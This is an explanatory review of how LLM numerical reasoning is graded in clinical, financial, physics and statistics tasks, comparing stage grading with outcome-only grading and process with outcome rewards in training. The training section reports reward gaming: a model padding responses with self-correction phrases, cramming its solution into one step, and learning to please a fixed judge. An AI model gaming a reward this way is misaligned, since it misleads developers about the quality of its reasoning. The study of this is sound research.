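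"Calculation" here covers all three stages. The filing specifies which items to add or subtract, so the model has to find the rule, collect the amounts and do the arithmetic. Only the reported total counts as extraction. The prompt forbids any explanation, so the model can't write out its working. The best model, Fin-o1-14B, was right only 13.86% of the time, but 71% of its responses failed on format and 9% on calculation. If those are shares of all responses, it got about 61% of the calculations right among responses with the correct format and reported total.

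Supplying the missing pieces gives clearer evidence than comparing labels. Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FinEval-KR*, did this with finance questions that need a single formula:

| Model | Question only | With values | With values and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

In Ocampo Osorio and colleagues' clinical test, by contrast, most of the gain came from supplying the formula. The finance models probably already knew more of the formulas. The names of the supplied variables may also have hinted at the formula, which would make the models look worse at extraction than they were.

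In their main evaluation, Dou and colleagues treat a correct final answer as proof of valid reasoning because the answers to new, multi-step questions are hard to guess. The share-value example in Chen and colleagues' *FinQA* is a reason to doubt this, because the system reached the correct answer without guessing, by following a wrong method that happened to work for those numbers.

Financial reference answers also need checking. Tang and colleagues revised 113 of 795 questions (14%) in one public test set and 60 of 200 (30%) in another. About half of the 113 had wrong reference answers, and the rest were ambiguous. One ambiguous question asked for a "range", which could mean the interval 70.18–81.05 or its width, 10.87. DeepSeek-V3's score on the first test set rose from 62% to 85% after the revision, even though the new grading was stricter. Scores on MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark,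 jumped similarly when Ye and colleagues replaced its labels.

### Physics

A physics solution often has no separate extraction stage, because the problem states its conditions in a few lines. The hard part is choosing the laws and building equations from them.

*PhysReason* (2025) contains 1,200 problems whose reference solutions average about eight steps. The best models at the time scored below 60% on final answers. Its step-level method matches each reference step to part of the response, grades that part and classifies the first error. The main types of error are applying a theorem wrongly, misunderstanding the physical process, misreading the conditions and miscalculating. The first two belong to the formula stage in the medical scheme, so a physics evaluator has reason to split that stage.

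*PHYBench* (2025) gives partial credit for a nearly correct final expression instead of grading the steps. The grader represents each expression as a tree of symbols and operations, then counts the changes needed to turn the model's tree into the reference tree. If *r* is that number divided by the size of the reference tree, the score is:

- 100 if *r* = 0
- 60 − 100*r* if *r* is between 0 and 0.6
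- 0 if *r* is higher

For example, a ball that slides from rest down a frictionless slope of height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. By a simple count, this expression has six parts. A model that answers √(*gh*) has left out one of them, so *r* is 1/6 and the score is about 43. The answer √(2*g*) is also missing one part and gets the same score, although it doesn't have the units of a speed. The score measures how similar two expressions look and is of little use for identifying which stage went wrong.

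Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36.9% of the expressions exactly right and averaged 49.5 with partial credit. Human experts got 61.9% exactly right and averaged 70.4. Newer models have made these results out of date as a measure of ability, but the results still show that partial credit can narrow the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver. Partial credit also gave higher scores than exact matching, whereas Wang and colleagues' clinical scores fell because a response had to pass every stage.

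Neither number measures how many correct answers had faulty working. Yeadon and colleagues' 16% is better evidence of this, because they checked the reasoning behind correct physics answers.

### Statistics

Some statistics questions fit the three stages. Suppose someone draws four balls, with replacement, from an urn with equal numbers of white and black balls. The probability that exactly two are white comes from the binomial formula with *n* = 4, *k* = 2 and *p* = 0.5, which gives 6 × 0.5⁴, or 0.375. An evaluator could grade the formula, the three values and the arithmetic separately.

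*Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026) uses this question but divides the marks differently. Human markers scored each response from 0 to 5 on the correctness of its answer (40% of the total), its step-by-step explanation (35%) and its reasoning (25%). The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and answered 50 questions.

| Model | Correctness | Explanation | Reasoning |
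|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 2.51 | 3.56 | 3.52 |
| LLaMA-3, fine-tuned on statistics | 3.40 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
| Mistral | 2.89 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned on statistics | 4.19 | 4.37 | 4.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 4.26 | 4.53 | 4.62 |

Correctness was the lowest score for every model, and the gap was widest for the weakest model. The markers evidently gave credit for sensible working that led to a wrong answer. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA's correctness score by 0.89 points but its explanation score by only 0.09, a difference that a single overall mark would not show.

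These grades are for qualities of the whole response, though, so a developer can't tell from a low explanation mark whether the model chose the wrong test, misread the sample size or skipped a step. The human markers also agreed less about explanation and reasoning than about correctness.

Nagarkar and colleagues tried three of the models as judges, with instructions similar to those given to the human markers. The judges matched the human ranking of responses better than measures of text similarity did, but they scored wrong answers too high. In one question, a gambler starts with $50 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin until the money reaches $0 or $200. The probability of reaching $200 is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A model answered 0.0519, and the DeepSeek judge gave that response 3.5 out of 5 on all three scales.

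*Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) tested 15 models on statistics exams, where they got 55% to 78% of the multiple-choice questions right. It found no evidence that the mix of topics differed between explanations of right and wrong answers. Checking which topics an explanation mentions is therefore not enough to evaluate it, since a model can discuss confidence intervals at length and still misinterpret one.

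### Where the three stages stop fitting

Scoring formula selection, entity extraction and arithmetic separately works best when one known formula answers the question and the text contains the values, as with a corrected sodium, a standard financial ratio or a binomial probability. Separate scoring fails in different ways on other problems.

**Several valid derivations.** For the ball on the slope, one student may equate the energy at the top and bottom, while another may work out the acceleration from the forces and then the speed from the distance. Both get √(2*gh*), but they share hardly any intermediate results. A grader that looks for the reference steps would fail one of them.

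The gambler's question has the same problem. The reference solution sets up an equation for every dollar amount from $0 to $200, while the model that answered 0.0519 used only five amounts, $50 apart. Using five amounts can work, because in a fair game a gambler with $50 is equally likely to reach $0 or $100 first, and the method gives 0.25 when carried out correctly. The model made its error later, when it let a ruined gambler return to the game. A grader who rejected the five amounts would mark the wrong step as the error. It is better to check whether each step follows from the ones before it, or to store several accepted solutions.

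**Modelling choices.** Analysts often have to decide what to measure before they can calculate it. One question in Wang and colleagues' *BigFinanceBench* concerns the software company Dayforce, whose management reported adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million. If an analyst treats spending on software development as a cost, the figure falls to $320.4 million. The question specifies this treatment, so it has one right answer. Otherwise, both figures could be defensible.

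Forecasts leave even more to judgment, because a growth rate for the next five years isn't in any document. A grader has no reference value and can only assess whether the assumption is reasonable. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test in which agents build financial models, has separate rubric categories for data extraction, the validity of assumptions, logical consistency and structure. Only data extraction closely matches a stage in the medical scheme.

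A proof may have no values to extract and no number to calculate. A model asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even could write that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16. The arithmetic is correct and the conclusion is true, but two examples don't prove a general rule. For a valid proof, the model could write the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1 and show that their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1). Grades for formula, values and arithmetic don't show whether each line follows from the previous ones, so the grader has to check that as well.

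## Choosing between stage grading and outcome-only grading

GPT-4o's accuracy on clinical calculations fell from 62.7% to 43.6% when Wang and colleagues graded every stage instead of only the final answer. Other things may have changed besides the grading, and the paper doesn't separate their effects, so the 19-point gap may not be the share of cases that GPT-4o got right with faulty working.

### Where the two figures come from

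With step-by-step prompting and no solved example, GPT-4o passed every stage on 146 of the 339 point-score cases (43.07%) and 264 of the 601 equation cases (43.93%). Overall, it passed every stage on 410 of 940 cases, or 43.6%.

The 62.7% appears only in the abstract, with no prompt or dataset version given. It could be 589 of the 940 cleaned cases or 657 of the original 1,048. The prompt matters because GPT-4o's stepwise score was 57.1% when the prompt included a solved example. If the 62.7% came from that same prompt, stepwise grading would lower the score by less than six points. The abstract compares its two figures directly, so they probably share a prompt, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

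Cleaning the data can't explain the fall. The 46 cases with reversed limits failed under the old check whatever the model answered, so removing them could only raise the score. If the 62.7% was measured on the original 1,048 cases, the same responses would have scored between 63.3% and 69.9% on the 940 that remained, and cleaning would have made the fall look smaller.

The tighter tolerance could have lowered the score only on equations, because point scores already needed an exact match. The paper doesn't report outcome-only results separately for equations and point scores, so readers can't check whether results fell further on equations than on point scores.

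The rule that every stage must pass probably accounts for much of the rest, but it also fails some responses with sound working. As calculated earlier, a judge that wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps could alone lower the score by about 12 points.

Anyone with the stored responses could separate the last two causes by grading the same 940 responses three times, first with the 5% rule, then with the stricter tolerance, and finally with the stricter tolerance plus the stage grades. The drop from the first score to the second would measure the effect of the stricter tolerance, and the drop from the second to the third would measure the effect of the stage grades.

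If both published figures describe the same 940 responses, 179 (30%) of the 589 answers that passed the old check failed the new one. Some of the 179 must have failed because of the tolerance, a faulty reference or a mistaken judge, so probably fewer than 30% of the right answers had faulty working.

### How often right answers rest on wrong steps

Both methods can pass wrong working and fail sound working, for different reasons:

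| | Wrong working passes | Sound working fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only grading | The answer falls in the accepted range anyway, as with the wrong sodium equation | The reference answer is wrong, the program can't read the response, or reasonable rounding falls outside the tolerance |
| Stage grading | The judge overlooks an error | The judge rejects a correct step, a reference value is wrong, or the model used a valid method that the reference lacks |

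Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often answers and steps disagree for a small model. They took 1,000 maths solutions by Qwen3-8B and had an LLM judge mark each step. Their counts cover 997 of the solutions:

| | Every step right | At least one step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong answer | 18 | 591 |

An outcome-only grader would pass 388 of these solutions, half of which contain a wrong step. It would fail only 18 solutions in which the judge marked every step correct. Some of those 18 may contain an error the judge missed, since correct steps should normally lead to a correct answer.

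Other studies report lower rates. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 16% of correct physics answers. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on training models to answer questions from retrieved documents, reports a flawed step in 26.8% of the 474 correct answers its model gave.

*GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of solutions with an unfaithful step still reach the right answer. An evaluator who grades only answers needs a different figure, the share of right answers that come from flawed solutions. In Xie and colleagues' maths sample, 25% of flawed solutions (194 of 785) reached the right answer, but 50% of right answers came from flawed solutions. Some of the flawed solutions in *GRACE* succeeded because the model corrected itself, which a clinical evaluator would usually accept.

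Flawed solutions also differ in how badly they go wrong. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, had mathematics teachers check whether each step was relevant to the question and followed from the steps before it. Among flawed solutions by older maths models, 52% of those whose steps all met both conditions reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the others. The sample had only about 50 flawed solutions, but the result suggests that many right answers with faulty working contain an isolated slip.

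It would be convenient if stronger models made the problem disappear. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, tested this with engineering problems generated from 150 templates. A program recalculated each sum that a model displayed and flagged any result that didn't follow from its own numbers. These are five of the 11 models:

| Model | Final-answer score | Calculations checked per response | Right answers with a flagged sum |
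|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 3.3 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 5.3 | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 5.7 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 10.2 | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 3.8 | 14.7% |

The two best models are almost tied on final answers, but Claude's right answers contain a flagged sum about 24 times as often as the other model's. A model that displays more arithmetic has more chances to make an error, but this can't fully explain the gap, because GLM-5.3 displays slightly more arithmetic than Claude and has far fewer flags. The rate of flagged sums therefore depends on the model and doesn't simply fall as accuracy rises.

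Some of these slips probably had no effect on the answer. The program reads only the visible response, and a model may calculate accurately in its hidden reasoning and then miscopy an intermediate figure. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the rate of slips for GPT-5.4 mini.

On the other hand, the table leaves out errors that aren't arithmetic. Gull and colleagues inserted a misstated rule into the reasoning behind each of 60 right answers. Their programs caught none of these errors, and each of four LLM judges caught at most about a third. In ordinary responses with right answers, the arithmetic program and a judge together found only 36% of the steps that experts had marked as flawed. A judge that compares one formula with one library entry has an easier task and might do better, but these results suggest that stage grading can miss the errors it is meant to find.

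### What each method costs

An outcome check needs one reference answer per case and a few lines of code. It costs almost nothing to run, and two evaluators who apply it to the same responses get the same score.

Wang and colleagues' stage grading takes four judge calls per case, or 3,760 calls over 940 cases for each combination of model and prompt. Their main table has 39 combinations, which comes to about 147,000 calls. Labelling error types takes more calls, because each of the eight types has its own prompt.

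The reference material probably costs more than the stage prompts, which are short because they leave out the patient's note. The Verified test set has 1,100 cases with one final answer each, but stage grading also needs about 6,560 values and 55 formulas, some with several acceptable versions, and someone has to keep all of them correct. When a guideline changes a formula, an outcome-only evaluator has to update only the answers, while a stage grader also has to update the formula and perhaps the list of inputs.

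Programs can do much of the grading more cheaply than a judge. Gull and colleagues use a program to match a model's intermediate results against the reference and send only the unmatched ones to a judge, between 11% and 24% of the total depending on the model. The same method would suit clinical equations, because their inputs and intermediate results are mostly numbers. It would also make the scores easier to reproduce, since fewer would depend on the judge.

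Outcome scores also depend on the evaluator's choices. GLM-5.3 ranked seventh of the 11 models in the engineering test, but 99 of its responses were empty because it reached the output limit. If Gull and colleagues had counted only responses that stated an answer, GLM-5.3 would have ranked first. Rounding also becomes more important as models improve. Of the 126 answers by the five best models that the check marked incorrect, 38 were within 0.2% of the target but failed because the question specified the number of digits.

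### The case for grading only the answer

A doctor who reads a creatinine clearance of 24.0 mL/min will choose the same dose however the model calculated it. So if an evaluator tests the model on a large sample of patients like those it will be used for, the share of right answers measures what matters for their care. A faulty method does harm only when it produces wrong numbers, and some of those will appear in the sample.

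This argument works only if the sample is large and representative, and MedCalc-Bench has about 19 cases per calculator. Suppose a model misremembers part of a scoring rule that affects one patient in 20. A sample of 19 would include no such patient 38% of the time, and the model could then get every answer right. Grading the formula could reveal the error in any case where the model wrote out the whole rule. A wide tolerance makes the problem worse, as the sodium case showed.

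The model's written steps can also affect care, because a doctor who reads them may copy a wrong value into the record or reuse a wrong equation.

A second argument for outcome-only grading is that it doesn't penalise unusual methods. Gull and colleagues give credit for each intermediate result on the reference route, so a model loses credit if it takes a valid shortcut that skips one. This is a serious objection to stage grading in physics and engineering, but a weaker one for clinical calculators, where the question usually names the formula. When two published versions of a calculator give different numbers, as with the MELD score and MELD 3.0, an outcome-only grader, like a stage grader, will reject the version that the reference answer doesn't use.

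Judge error is a harder objection to answer, because one false rejection at any stage fails the whole response. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by keeping the stage grades but dropping the all-or-nothing score. The formula pass rate, the extraction pass rate and ordinary final-answer accuracy are each useful on their own, and a mistaken formula verdict then affects only the formula pass rate.

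### Supplying the formula and giving two grades

Krohn-Grimberghe proposes an approach between the two methods. The prompt would contain the patient's note and the calculator's specification, with its formula, inputs, units and conversions. The model would return the extracted values and the result, which the evaluator would score separately. The evaluator would not grade formula selection, because doctors look formulas up.

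The two grades together still reveal a good deal about a response:

| Values | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No fault found |
| Right | Wrong | The model misapplied the formula, failed to convert a unit or slipped in the arithmetic |
| Wrong | Right | The value didn't affect the result, two errors cancelled out, or the reference value is wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the note, and may have made other errors |

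A program can assign both grades for most equations, so the scheme needs few judge calls and no formula judge. The scheme also removes much of the disagreement about which version to use, because the prompt states it. The specification must be complete, though. Krohn-Grimberghe forgot to include guidance on unit conversion in the open-book experiments and noticed only when examining GPT-5.2's errors.

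The scheme can't test whether a model would choose the right calculator, because the prompt supplies it. Krohn-Grimberghe argues elsewhere in the paper that an evaluation should cover the choice of calculator and unit converter, so the proposed scoring would need a third grade for those choices.

If a product looks up the formula, grading entity extraction and arithmetic is enough. A model that has to recall the formula from memory also needs a grade for formula selection, because its users depend on it to recall the right one.

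### Process and outcome feedback in training

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. They can reward it for the right final answer (outcome feedback) or for good steps (process feedback). *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of the two on school maths problems. Outcome feedback led to about as many right answers as process feedback and needed fewer labels. But the researchers needed process feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to get the steps right as well.

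Outcome feedback can improve clinical calculation. Mao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on generated cases with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and its accuracy on their test rose from 25.4% to 40.8%. They accepted formula answers only within 1% of the correct value, a limit that would have excluded the wrong sodium answer. They write that errors in knowledge, extraction and calculation all fell, but they give no counts, so it is unclear which stage improved most or whether the additional right answers came from sound working.

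Outcome feedback gives every step of a response the same reward or penalty, whether or not that step is right. In Xie and colleagues' sample, 18.2% of the steps in right answers were wrong and would still have earned the reward, while 49.9% of the steps in wrong answers were right and would have earned the penalty. In their alternative, GPT-5 first wrote a checklist for each problem. A judge assigns each item to a step, and the training program adds a reward for that step to the usual reward for the answer. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests.

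| Reward during training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answer (a method called DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Checklist, with one score for the whole response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Final answer, plus a checklist score for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Step rewards gave the best results, but the final-answer reward alone achieved 72% of the total gain for the smaller model and 83% for the larger one. The last two rows show that attaching the checklist scores to particular steps adds about three points. This is a useful but modest gain for a method that needs a checklist for every problem and a judge throughout training.

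Step rewards also give a model new ways to score well without reasoning better. After training with one checklist score per response, Qwen3-8B averaged 25 self-correction phrases per problem on a hard competition, up from about one before training. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to a reward for visible effort. Scoring the steps separately reduced the average to 15. But when the researchers removed the part of their method that compares the same step across several attempts, average accuracy fell to 56.8% and the model began putting its whole solution into a single step.

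Developers can use step grades more cautiously, to choose training examples. In *PRO-Step*, preferring examples with the right answer would select flawed reasoning 19.8% of the time, and using step scores cut this to 10.7%. Do and colleagues similarly filter out low-quality steps before training and report higher accuracy than with simpler filters. Using grades only for selection relies less on the judge, because the model never learns directly from the judge's grades.

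All these step-based results come from mathematics and question answering. Clinical calculations have an advantage for this kind of training because a program can check the extracted values and the arithmetic, without a judge that the model could learn to please. But every wrong reference value would produce a wrong reward.

### Which method suits which purpose

Outcome-only grading is usually better for ranking models. The evaluator should use one corrected version of the dataset, give every model the same prompt and output limit, and count unreadable answers separately. If the best models tie, repeated testing may separate them without stage grades. Muse Glimmer 30B and GPT-5.4 mini both scored 96.9% in Gull and colleagues' test, but Muse solved all 15 versions of 81% of the problem templates, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4 mini.

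Harder tasks can also help separate models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored within four points of each other on a popular maths test. On one of their own tasks, in which a program checks every line of a proof, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49%. Both the tasks and the grading differ, so this doesn't show that grading the steps would separate models on clinical calculations. Flag rates are a poor tie-breaker because a model can lower its rate by showing less of its working.

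A developer who wants to find and fix faults needs stage grades, but not for every response. Suppose a model gets 80% of 940 cases right. Grading the 188 failures and a random 100 of the right answers takes 1,152 judge calls instead of 3,760. The failures show what to fix first, and the sample shows how often right answers have faulty working, which outcome-only grading misses. If 16 of the 100 have faulty working, the true rate among right answers is probably between 10% and 24%. Follow-through grades are best for this purpose, and the developer should confirm the diagnosis by giving the model the missing formula, values or calculator.

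Approving a clinical tool requires both grading methods and much larger samples. Even with a perfect score on 19 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 15%. A hospital would need about 300 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that a calculator is wrong less than 1% of the time. Those cases should come from the hospital's own notes, be run through the finished product, and include some where the right response is to decline. Wang and colleagues call passing a test like theirs "necessary but not sufficient" for clinical use, partly because the notes in their test are tidier than real records.

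Experts should also grade each stage in a sample of the tool's responses, with particular attention to values that could change treatment. If the tool uses coded calculators, the hospital can test their formulas and arithmetic once, as software, so that experts can spend most of their time checking extraction and whether the tool chose a suitable calculator.

It is sensible to start training with a reward for the final answer, using checked labels and a tight tolerance. Developers can then add rewards for extracted values and arithmetic that a program can verify, and see whether accuracy improves on cases the model hasn't trained on. They should keep one judge and one set of cases out of training. A model that has learned to satisfy a particular judge will score well with that judge even if its working hasn't improved.
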